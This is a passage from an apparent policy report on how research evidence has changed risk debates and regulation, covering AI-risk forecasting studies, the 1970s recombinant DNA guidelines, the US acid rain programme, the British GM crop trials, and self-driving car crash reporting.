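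The 5% figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate for a single piece of evidence, made by people who may not know how they will react. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) is the institute's later version of the study for the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the original's referred to "potential and pitfalls".

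### Looking for better questions

The weak results could also mean that the participants failed to think of the right questions. The institute tested another way of finding such questions in a project from May 2022 to October 2023. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewers asked them to name events that might happen on the way to human extinction from AI, typically at three dates before 2100, and to say how much each event would change their forecast. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of such a path, in which each event makes the next more or less likely. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

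The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers would affect their views. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. Among questions with later answers, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

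The best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffective response, reached 6.34% of the maximum VOI score. The second best, at 3.55%, was about AI systems depriving many people of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year or preventing at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions, on whether a research effort to align highly advanced AI would succeed, reached only 0.28%.

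As expected, the questions designed to be informative were more informative than popular questions on forecasting websites, but the size of the difference suggests that the websites could do much better. Only 7% of their AI questions were about harms, compared with 20% of those from the interviews. The findings are hard to apply to policy because the superforecasters' most informative events are disasters, which governments are trying to prevent, so regulators can't run them as experiments. Regulators can only make sure that someone records smaller failures of the same kind, which may be less persuasive.

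The method is also labour-intensive, because each question requires long interviews and careful drafting. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews and help from language models. Their ratings included snap forecasts made in a minute or less, which makes them even less reliable than the ten-minute ones in the adversarial collaboration. The ninefold advantage comes from the ratings of eight sceptical superforecasters, so it shows that interviews can uncover questions that matter to sceptics, but not that the answers would bring the two camps together.

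## Genetic engineering rules that were relaxed as evidence came in, 1974–1982

The forecasters in those studies had to guess how they would react to evidence that did not exist yet. In the 1970s, molecular biologists had to react to real evidence as it came in. They stopped some of their own experiments because of a hazard nobody had observed, worked under strict rules while they studied it, and were free of most of those rules by 1982.

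The rules concerned *recombinant DNA*, DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973, biologists could cut DNA with an enzyme, splice the pieces together and copy the result inside a bacterium. They mostly used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) isolated from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Some feared that an altered strain might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread. In a case study of the episode for an AI safety institute, Katja Grace gives cancer-causing gut bacteria as a prominent example of what they feared.

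### A voluntary pause

The worry grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned in 1971. He intended to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. A microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed account. Donald Fredrickson was not a neutral observer, because he directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, from 1975 to 1981.

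In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA from other viruses or to *plasmids*, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The request had no legal force, and many scientists disliked it, but Berg (1995) recalls that everyone complied.

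About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, called for an end to the pause without the detailed restrictions being proposed. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who helped organise the meeting, asked what had changed in six months. It was a good question, because the pause had given scientists time but produced few data. Two British bacteriologists did present experiments suggesting that K-12 seldom passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such arguments. On the last morning the participants voted to resume work under safeguards, with only four or five, including Watson, voting against.

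### Permission tied to containment

An NIH advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day. By Singer's account, it then worked for a year and a half on the full guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976.

The guidelines set conditions on the laboratory and the organism for each class of experiment, according to how dangerous the experiment might be. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, NIH's parent department, described four levels of physical containment, from P1, a laboratory with standard equipment, to P4, a specially designed one where researchers wore full-body protection. The conditions on the organism were a form of "biological containment", which Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, had argued for at Asilomar. It meant using bacteria and carrier DNA that could not survive outside the laboratory. DNA from mammals needed stricter containment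 than most because it was more likely to contain something that infects humans. Researchers could sometimes work in a less secure laboratory if they used a more heavily disabled bacterium. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment.

Because permission depended on containment, NIH could respond to reassuring evidence about one class of experiment by lowering the containment level for that class only. This made modest evidence more useful than it was to the two regulators in the earlier example, who had a single threshold. A scale with four levels has several thresholds, so a smaller change in belief can be enough to cross one.

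The NIH guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, according to Fredrickson in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, but they hardly changed for two and a half years. NIH had said it would revise them often but had not written down how, so opponents of the research could attack the way NIH made any change as well as the change itself. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate it. NIH's committee began a revision in January 1977 and presented it that September. The new rules took effect 16 months later, on 2 January 1979, after two public hearings and 170 letters of comment.

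The 1979 rules exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and added a procedure for further changes. The committee discussed each proposal and the public's comments in an open session, and the NIH director then decided (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Revisions now came about every three months. One in January 1980 lowered the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used. By about 1982, local institutions handled most of the oversight that remained, and little of it was central. The guidelines still exist, and the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists most cloning in K-12 as exempt, except when the DNA comes from dangerous pathogens.

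### What the biologists tested

The evidence that did most to loosen the rules came from specialists in infection. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the 1976 guidelines lacked advice from these specialists, who knew better how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. In June 1977, specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review old and new information about the strain, and concluded that it could not realistically become an epidemic pathogen. After decades in laboratories it could no longer establish itself in a healthy gut, and a single fragment of foreign DNA would not supply the many traits a bacterium needs to infect people and spread.

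Much of this knowledge was available in 1975, so a good part of the disagreement came from who took part in the discussions, and a workshop was enough to resolve that part. But the workshop's main conclusion was about whether K-12 could become a dangerous germ. It was less informative about whether K-12 might transfer new genes to hardier bacteria, or whether viral DNA carried into the body by a harmless bacterium might escape and cause an infection.

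Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, designed an experiment on the viral question. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice, so that mice would be a fair test of the danger. They planned to splice the virus's DNA into K-12, give the bacteria to mice and check whether the animals became infected.

To interpret the result, they also needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan, Rowe, Martin and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Mice that ate the DNA did not become infected. In the main experiments, also published in 1979, live K-12 carrying the viral DNA did not infect mice either.

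These results were strong evidence against one feared route to disease. They were weaker evidence about other viruses and no evidence about bacteria that make toxins. They also showed that the bare DNA was not harmless, since injecting a tiny amount could infect a mouse.

The animal tests were simple, but the study took more than two years from planning to publication. In May 1977 opponents sued to block it, and the court did not rule for the government until March 1978. The safety rules also hindered the study. Fredrickson writes in a later memoir that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to measure the risks, because the experiments that could show whether the work was dangerous were among those the rules restricted most.

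### Who changed their minds

Watson had turned against the restrictions by February 1975, before either Falmouth or the polyoma study. Most of the other prominent reversals came in 1977. That October, a signatory of the 1974 request wrote that three years of experience and the near-unanimous view of infectious disease experts had removed the original concern. Members of the 1974 committee also drafted a joint statement calling their earlier fears exaggerated. The Harvard Crimson's *Recombinant DNA* (1977) reported that the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis said at an NIH hearing in December that much of the evidence pointed to far less danger than people had assumed. By early 1979 Singer, one of the first to urge caution, worried that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to replace the remaining mandatory rules with a voluntary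 code.

These people moved much further than the AI forecasters did in eight weeks of argument. They had new evidence and had spent several years using the technology without an accident. The draft statement counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Even if someone would have noticed every accident, that record can rule out, with 95% confidence, only an accident rate above about 1.2% per study. A rate well below that would still be alarming if one accident could start an epidemic. The argument that K-12 could not survive in the gut was much more informative, because it explained why accidents would be harmless.

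Not all critics outside the field were persuaded. Fredrickson observed that opposition came to focus on "due process" for changing and administering the rules. NIH and its parent department responded by involving more people in the decision. In December 1978 the advisory committee gained 14 members, including six who were not biologists. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that the committee's deliberations were already open to the public, partly to avoid charges of secrecy. Fredrickson thought that by the end even the fiercest dissident could not complain of a lack of consultation. The policy dispute seems to have ended partly because the evidence persuaded scientists and partly because the procedure gave their opponents less to object to.

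### Whether the evidence produced the consensus

The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) that the controversy ended because governments, companies, scientists and sections of the public exerted their interests, not because research had resolved the technical problems. Her book *Molecular Politics* covers the meetings in Falmouth, Bethesda and Ascot in a chapter on "the politics of risk assessment", and puts "new evidence" in quotation marks.

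The order of events gives this view some support:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1977 | Falmouth workshop |
| July 1977 | The workshop's chairman writes to the NIH director, and the *New York Times* prints "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All" |
| September 1977 | NIH's committee formally proposes looser rules |
| 1978 | A journal publishes the workshop's proceedings |
| January 1979 | The looser rules take effect |
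| March 1979 | A journal publishes the polyoma baseline study |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for some K-12 experiments |

The newspaper reported the good news months before outsiders could check the full proceedings, and the first major relaxation of the rules came before the baseline for the main animal experiment was published. NIH officials may have known the results earlier, but the public didn't.

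Scientists also had a great deal to gain. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that biochemists at Stanford alone held over $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant DNA projects. It quoted Rowe, who sat on NIH's advisory committee and worked on the polyoma study, on what the research meant to young geneticists: "You're dead if you don't do it." The article also described junior faculty at Harvard who feared that objecting to senior colleagues' work would hurt their careers. In *Dealing With Experts*, an essay for a radical science magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) argued that the researchers' personal gains and risks differed from the public's. Signatories of the 1974 request announced their change of mind in statements opposing regulation by Congress.

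Still, the desire for grants and discoveries cannot be the whole explanation, because the same people had much the same incentives in 1974, when they asked for the moratorium. The reassurance about K-12 also came largely from infectious disease specialists, whose careers presumably depended less on the outcome. Even when scientists have a selfish reason to welcome a finding, it can still be correct.

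A comparison with Britain does not settle the argument either. British and American rules differed between 1976 and 1978, when laboratory workers' unions had seats on the British advisory body, and then became similar again. They may have done so because both countries had seen the same evidence or because both were worried about losing a new industry to foreign competitors. Wright's case is most convincing on the risks that had been studied least. The specialists at Falmouth had good reasons to dismiss an epidemic of K-12, but people soon cited their conclusion as though it covered the whole field.

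The feared disasters never happened, which suggests that relaxing the rules was right, but not that anyone in 1978 knew enough to be sure. Fredrickson likewise says that the later safety record is no reason to call Asilomar a mistake. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's committee, defends the caution in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most, and blames the worst of the delay on the lack of a procedure for revising the rules. If he is right, the precautions caused a fairly short delay, which could have been shorter if NIH had decided in 1976 how new evidence would change the rules.

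### Why the question could be answered

The biologists had a specific hazard to investigate, which was whether the bacterium could live in a human gut and spread. Infectious disease specialists know how to study that question, and a clear no removes most of the reason for concern. The Falmouth meeting did not address broader worries about genetic engineering, such as its effect on society. Work on K-12 also did not show what would happen if someone released an altered organism on purpose, a question that came up again with field trials of genetically modified crops.

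The evidence was also relatively easy to gather. Bacteria multiply quickly, researchers could use mice in place of people, and a failed safety test in a secure laboratory would have harmed no people. Most studies used K-12, which remained the standard strain for years, so findings about it applied to most of the field and stayed relevant. Biological tests of AI models can be just as specific about the danger, but developers may replace a model before the results are out.

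NIH could enforce its rules without a new law because the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose that money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH imposed penalties that affected both his current grants and his chances of getting new ones. NIH could not use funding to enforce the rules on private companies, although some, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, submitted their plans voluntarily.

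An obvious drawback of the arrangement was that the agency promoting the research also judged its safety. Walters thinks it worked reasonably well but sees a good argument for separating the two jobs in future. Governments that want evidence about frontier AI, however, have little control over private companies through the threat of withdrawing research grants, because those companies pay for most of the development themselves.

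## Government research on acid rain and genetically modified crops

Governments can also pay for evidence themselves. The United States studied acid rain throughout the 1980s, and Britain ran large field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops around 2000. In both cases, politicians hoped that research would settle a public argument.

### Ten years of research on acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur and nitrogen pollution, mostly from burning fossil fuels, turns into acid in the air. By about 1980, scientists were reporting damage to lakes and forests in the northeastern United States and blaming coal-burning power stations in the Midwest. In *Science and Environmental Policy* (2000), Sarewitz describes the dispute as one between one region's environment and another's economy.

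President Jimmy Carter proposed a ten-year research programme on acid rain in August 1979, and Congress authorized it in June 1980, according to the National Academies. The resulting National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) brought together 13 federal agencies. In 1987 Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) described its purpose as helping to resolve the scientific uncertainties and to determine "if and how" the country should control acid rain.

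Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* (1990) puts the programme's total cost at $537 million, while Schindler's *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (1992) puts it at $570 million and counts more than 3,000 participating scientists. Critics of strict pollution controls said the controls could cost up to $5 billion a year. At that rate, the whole programme cost about as much as six weeks of controls, and it would have been well worth the money if it had led to a noticeably better law.

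*The EOS Program* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how NAPAP lost the group responsible for turning its findings into policy advice. The group planned to publish an assessment in 1985 that would estimate the current damage, state how uncertain the estimates were, and explain what the uncertainty meant for policy. Updates would follow in 1987 and 1989. But NAPAP's management changed in 1985, and the new managers disbanded the group. The first assessment came out two years late, and the updates never appeared, because the agencies preferred to spend the money on other research. NAPAP continued to report its results in great technical detail, so advocates on each side could pick the facts that suited them.

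NAPAP's 1987 report caused a scandal. Its summary described acid rain as a small and exaggerated problem, partly because few American lakes had a pH below 5. (A lower pH means more acidic, and each whole step is a tenfold change.) David Schindler, a Canadian lake ecologist, objected that earlier studies had found biological damage starting just below pH 6. In one experiment, a lake lost about a third of its species as its pH fell from 6.5 to 5.05, yet it counted as undamaged by NAPAP's standard. The programme's director resigned, and a NAPAP representative later retracted the summary at a congressional hearing.

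The two sides disagreed about what counted as damage, so more measurements could not have settled this dispute. NAPAP could have set a threshold in 1980, before anyone knew how many lakes would count as damaged.

### What the programme found, and when

A new director, James Mahoney, opened NAPAP's drafts to outside criticism, and the final report accepted the threshold of pH 6. Its main findings were:

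- **Lakes and streams.** Only 4% of the lakes sampled were acidic, according to Reason's *No Pap* (1990). Schindler reports that acid deposition was the cause for 47% of the acidic lakes and 75% of the acidic streams in the eastern United States.
- **Forests and crops.** NAPAP found little evidence that acid rain had caused trees to decline, except for red spruce at high elevations, and no evidence that it harmed crops.
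- **Materials and air.** Acid rain eroded buildings and statues. The pollution behind it also reduced visibility across much of the East and endangered some people's health.

The most convincing work on lakes used fossil algae. Different species tolerate different levels of acidity, so their remains in dated layers of mud show how a lake's acidity has changed. In the Adirondack Mountains of New York, most lakes that originally had a pH below 6 became more acidic during the 20th century. The timing was consistent with acid rain but not with changes in land use, the main rival explanation.

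The finding on forests was less secure. NAPAP did not set up its forest programme until 1985, and Schindler calls this work weak because of the late start. The Hubbard Brook Research Foundation describes later research that found acid deposition had contributed to the decline of red spruce throughout the eastern United States and of sugar maple in parts of Pennsylvania. However, Peterson and Shriner (2004), in *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface*, say most specialists familiar with the forest inventory data came to blame drought for the slower tree growth that had caused alarm in the 1980s.

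When Mahoney presented the final draft in 1990, he said the findings ruled out both the view that acid rain was "a flat-out crisis" and the view that it was no problem at all. Both sides welcomed the report. The National Coal Association said it showed there was time to find cheaper solutions, and an Environmental Protection Agency official said it clearly linked emissions to environmental damage. These statements are compatible because the first is about how urgently to act and the second is about cause, so agreeing on the cause did not produce agreement on what to do.

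By then Congress was already working on the Clean Air Act amendments, which took effect in November 1990. The Online Books Page's *More about National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (U.S.). Office of the Director* dates the published version of NAPAP's "1990" assessment to 1991. The amendments required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall 10 million tons below their 1980 level and let power companies trade permits to pollute. Sarewitz argues that the permits made agreement possible by easing Midwestern lawmakers' fears about the cost, and that the law reflected little of what NAPAP had learned.

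NAPAP's Oversight Review Board concluded in 1991 that such programmes should give assessment priority over research, because findings help policymakers only when someone interprets them for the decision at hand. In *NAPAP*, Russell calls the programme a long-term scientific success and a short-term policy disappointment, with "virtually nil" influence on the law. Russell blames poor assessment and late communication, but also politicians who wanted a law more than a full explanation of the issues. Given those priorities, even a timely report might have been ignored.

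*The Need for Expert Judgment*, a chapter of *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), adds that most experts' general view of acid rain hardly changed during the programme. Scientists outside NAPAP already thought the evidence justified action, and much of that evidence came from work NAPAP had directly or indirectly supported. NAPAP's reports nevertheless emphasised the remaining uncertainties. The final assessment came too late to influence the law, but individual results had been reaching scientists for years, which helps to explain why some later accounts credit the programme with the law.

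The research became more useful after Congress acted. Peterson and Shriner point out that NAPAP's survey of lakes in the 1980s gave scientists a baseline for judging whether the law was working. Two decades later, NAPAP (2011) reported that the cuts in power station emissions were still too small for the most sensitive regions to recover fully. Evidence that comes too late for one decision can therefore inform later ones, as long as researchers keep collecting it.

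### The British farm trials

In 1998 the British government worked with SCIMAC, an industry group, to set up trials of crops that tolerate powerful weedkillers. According to *The field-scale evaluation of herbicide-tolerant genetically modified crops conducted in the UK*, a consortium of scientists ran the trials and answered to an independent scientific committee.

Farmers can spray these crops with a broad-spectrum herbicide, which kills almost every other plant in the field. That makes weeding easier, but insects and farmland birds feed on weeds and their seeds. The trials, known as the Farm Scale Evaluations, tested whether growing the GM crops affected wildlife differently from growing conventional ones. The *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the data might overturn, was that the two did not differ in their effect on wildlife (Heard, Woiwod and colleagues, *An introduction to the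 Farm-Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, 2003).

The researchers used about 60 fields for each of four crops: beet, maize, spring oilseed rape and winter oilseed rape. They split every field in two. On one half, chosen at random, the farmer grew the GM variety with its matching herbicide. On the other, the farmer grew a conventional variety and controlled weeds in the usual way. The researchers then counted weeds, seeds and insects on both halves.

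Splitting the fields removed many possible explanations for a difference between the crops. Soil, weather and weeds vary enormously between farms, but conditions are nearly the same in both halves of a field. If one farm had 1,000 weeds on its conventional half and 500 on its GM half, and another had 40 and 20, the ratio of GM to conventional counts would be 0.5 on both farms. The researchers could average these ratios across farms without letting the weediest fields dominate the result.

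They published the results for the three spring-sown crops in October 2003 and those for winter rape in 2005:

| Crop | Weeds on the GM half | Insects on the GM half |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Weed mass and seed production between a sixth and a third of the conventional level | Fewer bees and butterflies |
| Spring oilseed rape | Similar reductions to beet | Fewer butterflies |
| Maize | 82% more weed mass late in the season and 87% more seed | More bees and butterflies at some times of year |
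| Winter oilseed rape | Fewer broad-leaved weeds but more grasses | Fewer bees and butterflies |

The herbicides, not the inserted genes, caused the differences in wildlife, as Walgate noted in *Mixed results in GM crop trial* (2003). The weedkiller used with GM beet and rape was more effective than farmers' usual methods, but in maize the usual method was harsher. The trials therefore could not show whether genetic modification in general was good or bad for wildlife, because a GM crop sprayed differently might have given a different result.

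The effects were also modest compared with those of other choices farmers make, such as which crop to plant. *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes* (2003) found that the numbers of some insect groups differed up to tenfold between crops, while differences between GM and conventional management were relatively small.

### The atrazine objection

The maize result had an obvious weakness. Most of the conventional maize had been treated with atrazine, a persistent weedkiller that the European Union decided to withdraw just as the results came out. GM maize had outperformed a method that farmers would soon have to give up, and opponents argued that this made the comparison worthless for deciding what to allow in future.

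In *Ban on triazine herbicides likely to reduce but not negate relative benefits*, the scientists (Perry, Firbank and colleagues, 2004) reanalysed the data, comparing the GM maize with conventional maize on which farmers had used other herbicides. This was about a quarter of the conventional maize, The Independent reported. The GM halves still had about 1.5 times as much wildlife, an advantage roughly a third smaller than the original estimate.

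This is reassuring about the direction of the effect but less so about its size. A quarter of 60 fields is only 15. The farmers had chosen their own weedkillers, so those who avoided atrazine may have been unusual, and nobody could be sure what the others would use after the ban. *Bogus comparison in GM maize trial*, by the campaign group GMWatch, said that almost all the conventional maize had received either atrazine or another herbicide from the same family, which the EU was also banning. If so, very few fields could show what farming without any of these chemicals would be like.

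GMWatch also complained that the paper had been rushed out just before the government announced its decision. Perry and colleagues disclosed that two of them had contracts with the crop protection division of Bayer CropScience, the company that wanted to sell the GM maize. The contracts concerned sugar beet, had nothing to do with GM crops, and were each worth less than £5,000 a year. They are weak grounds for dismissing the analysis, but they gave opponents something to attack in a bitter dispute.

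In March 2004 the government kept closely to the trial results, opposing commercial growing of the GM beet and spring rape as managed in the trials and approving the maize on conditions. Bayer withdrew the maize within weeks, saying the conditions were too restrictive, according to Mail & Guardian's *GM ban gives time to reflect* (2004). The trials had changed the government's decision, but British farmers ended up with none of the crops, including the maize, which had done well.

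### Why one programme informed a decision and the other did not

The British scientists settled their main question before collecting the data. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003) describe a single hypothesis for each crop and intense outside scrutiny of the planned analysis. This made it hard for anyone to change the standard after seeing which side the results favored, which had been possible with NAPAP's acidity thresholds.

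Agreeing on the question did not stop people from disputing the trials. Times Higher Education's *New report questions scientific validity of UK GM crop trials* (2003) reported that campaigners were challenging the results before any had appeared. Thomas (2003) explains in *GM trials come a cropper* that some feared the statistics would miss effects large enough to matter ecologically. But the agreement did narrow the later argument about maize to one assumption, which researchers could partly check with data they already had. They might have avoided that dispute by deciding beforehand what to do if normal farming practice changed. Tests that compare an AI model with other tools face the same difficulty, because those tools may soon be out of date.

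The British results also arrived in time, largely because the government could wait for them. The industry had agreed not to grow the crops commercially until the trials were over, so the delay cost companies sales but allowed no further harm to wildlife. Acid rain, by contrast, kept falling while NAPAP studied it. Schindler accuses officials in the Reagan administration of using the slogan "not enough is known" to justify both generous research funding and the lack of controls. A long study is much easier to defend when the activity is on hold, and developers are unlikely to stop releasing AI models for several years while researchers study them.

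Both disputes were about interests and values as well as facts. The argument over acid rain was also about whether Midwestern electricity customers and coal miners should bear the cost of protecting lakes elsewhere. In Britain, many people objected to GM crops for reasons that counting weeds could not address. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) cites surveys in which majorities in many European countries said they would refuse GM food even if it were safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper. They worried about the motives of multinational companies, the future of European farming and secretive decision-making.

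### Whether more research makes such disputes worse

Sarewitz goes further, arguing that research can harden conflicts of this kind even when scientists do it well. Nature is so complicated that good research produces many true facts, and no neutral method exists for combining them into a single picture. People therefore select the facts that fit their values, and more research gives each side more facts to choose from. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity".

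Academic disciplines make the problem worse, because their methods tend to favour certain concerns. Sarewitz gives the example of a dispute over a 2001 paper that reported genes from GM maize in native Mexican varieties. Scientists who engineered plants judged the paper by the standards of laboratory genetics and called it worthless. An ecologist who studied how genes spread in the wild accepted that it had flaws but thought part of it was sound and important. Farmers and ecologists could disagree in a similar way about the British trials, because a farmer would see a field with few weeds as a success and an ecologist would see it as a loss, even if both accepted the weed count.

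Sarewitz also argues that uncertainty tends to grow with the political stakes, because more institutions and disciplines start to examine the question. For over a decade, government scientists estimated that 0.1 to 1 millimetre of water a year flowed through the rock at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste store. Under pressure from critics, the government dug a tunnel and found traces of fallout from nuclear tests, which meant water had travelled 300 metres down in under 50 years. Outside experts then widened the range to 1 to 30 millimetres.

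This example can support the opposite conclusion, that a programme has not necessarily failed if it increases disagreement among experts who had been confident for bad reasons. The early estimates agreed with one another, but they were probably wrong, and the department that produced them wanted the project to go ahead. Greater uncertainty was an improvement because it was closer to the truth.

Sarewitz proposes that politicians argue openly about values first, then use science to pursue the goals they choose. During a "quiet period" in a deadlocked dispute, anyone making a scientific claim in a public debate would also have to declare their values and interests. His model is the disputed US presidential election of 2000, which courts settled in 36 days without establishing exactly how many votes each candidate had received in Florida. Most people accepted the outcome.

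But an election has to produce a winner by a deadline, under rules that both sides accepted beforehand, and environmental disputes often have neither a deadline nor agreed rules. Values also depend partly on facts. Someone who cares about trout cannot judge power stations without knowing whether their emissions kill fish.

The best reply to Sarewitz is that research can discredit some claims in a dispute even when it cannot settle the dispute. The work on fossil algae made it hard to maintain that changes in land use had acidified the Adirondack lakes. NAPAP had said in 1987 that rapid cuts in emissions would do lakes little good, but it concluded in its final report that the lakes would recover fairly quickly. The British trials undermined claims that herbicide-tolerant crops are always better, or always worse, for wildlife. In each case people still disagreed about what to do.

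Sarewitz's cases also can't show that research made the disputes worse. Governments tend to commission large studies of questions that are already bitterly contested, so these studies would often coincide with long, bitter arguments even if the research helped. To find out, one would have to compare similar disputes with and without large research programmes.

His argument probably applies better to AI policy than to forecasts of catastrophe. Concerned and sceptical forecasters both want to avoid human extinction, and much of their disagreement is about whether it is likely, which is a question of fact even if nobody can answer it yet. Better forecasts would not settle how much economic growth or freedom to build and use AI each group would give up to reduce a small risk, because that is a question of values.

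## Crash reporting for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a closer precedent for AI policy than acid rain or GM crops, because they are AI systems that the public already uses. American regulators have required companies to file data on them for about a decade, probably longer than any government has for another AI system in public use. People mainly wanted to know whether the cars were safer than human drivers, but for most of that time no one could determine this from the official data.

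### Disengagements in California

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads must report each year how many miles the cars drove autonomously and how often they *disengaged*, meaning the system switched off or a human safety driver took over. According to Claims Journal (2020), this was then the only standardised measure of the technology.

The number of disengagements per mile doesn't measure how often something dangerous happens. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements in 2016, and none ended in an accident. The rate depends heavily on how cautious the safety drivers are and which takeovers a company decides to count. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that companies could disclose some disengagements and leave out nearly identical ones. A company testing in quiet suburbs can also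 get a better rate than one testing in central San Francisco, even if its software is worse.

The results were a poor way to rank companies. Mercedes reported one intervention every 1.46 miles in 2018, according to AECCafe's *State reports show that robot cars aren't ready for public roads*. In the year to November 2020, the leaders were Waymo (owned by Google's parent company), at 29,945 miles per disengagement, and Cruise (then owned mostly by General Motors, or GM), at 28,520, according to Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The 20,000-fold gap between Mercedes's 2018 figure and Waymo's 2020 figure surely overstates the difference in their software. Although Cruise's figure was within 5% of Waymo's, California suspended Cruise's permit within three years.

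A company could also improve its figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, told The Verge that the reports were "effectively meaningless" and that he would rather see a standard test before anyone got a permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which collects the reports, warned against using them to compare companies. The reports are more useful for studying why systems fail, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used them for that purpose.

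### The federal order of 2021

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, began collecting crash reports under a Standing General Order, which initially applied to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and *Level 2* systems, which steer and control speed but need a human driver's constant attention. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

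NHTSA has amended the order three times. These are the deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days | Five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | Five days | No report |
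| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Middle of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | Middle of the next month, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

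The 2025 amendment mostly loosened the rules. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, which had been one day, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. Companies no longer have to report many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car, or file monthly when they have nothing to report. NHTSA also dropped postcodes from the form, but restored them in September 2025. Postcodes help researchers judge how difficult the roads were.

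In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years and said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It expected about 9,600 reports a year from around 110 companies, taking some 19,200 hours of work. It rejected proposals to add near misses, total mileage and independent verification, mainly because of the burden. NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring (2026).

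NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would need these details to work out what went wrong. Consumer Reports (2026) argued that the account of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

Companies also only have to report crashes they know about. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks after it happened, and of one in Philadelphia from federal investigators a month after it happened. According to Consumer Reports, Ford was already collecting data from its cars for its own purposes, but had not set up the system to transmit crash data. A company that monitors its cars closely will therefore report more crashes than one that does not, and may look more dangerous. NHTSA warns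 about this in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, its guide to the data.

### Cruise's missing 20 feet

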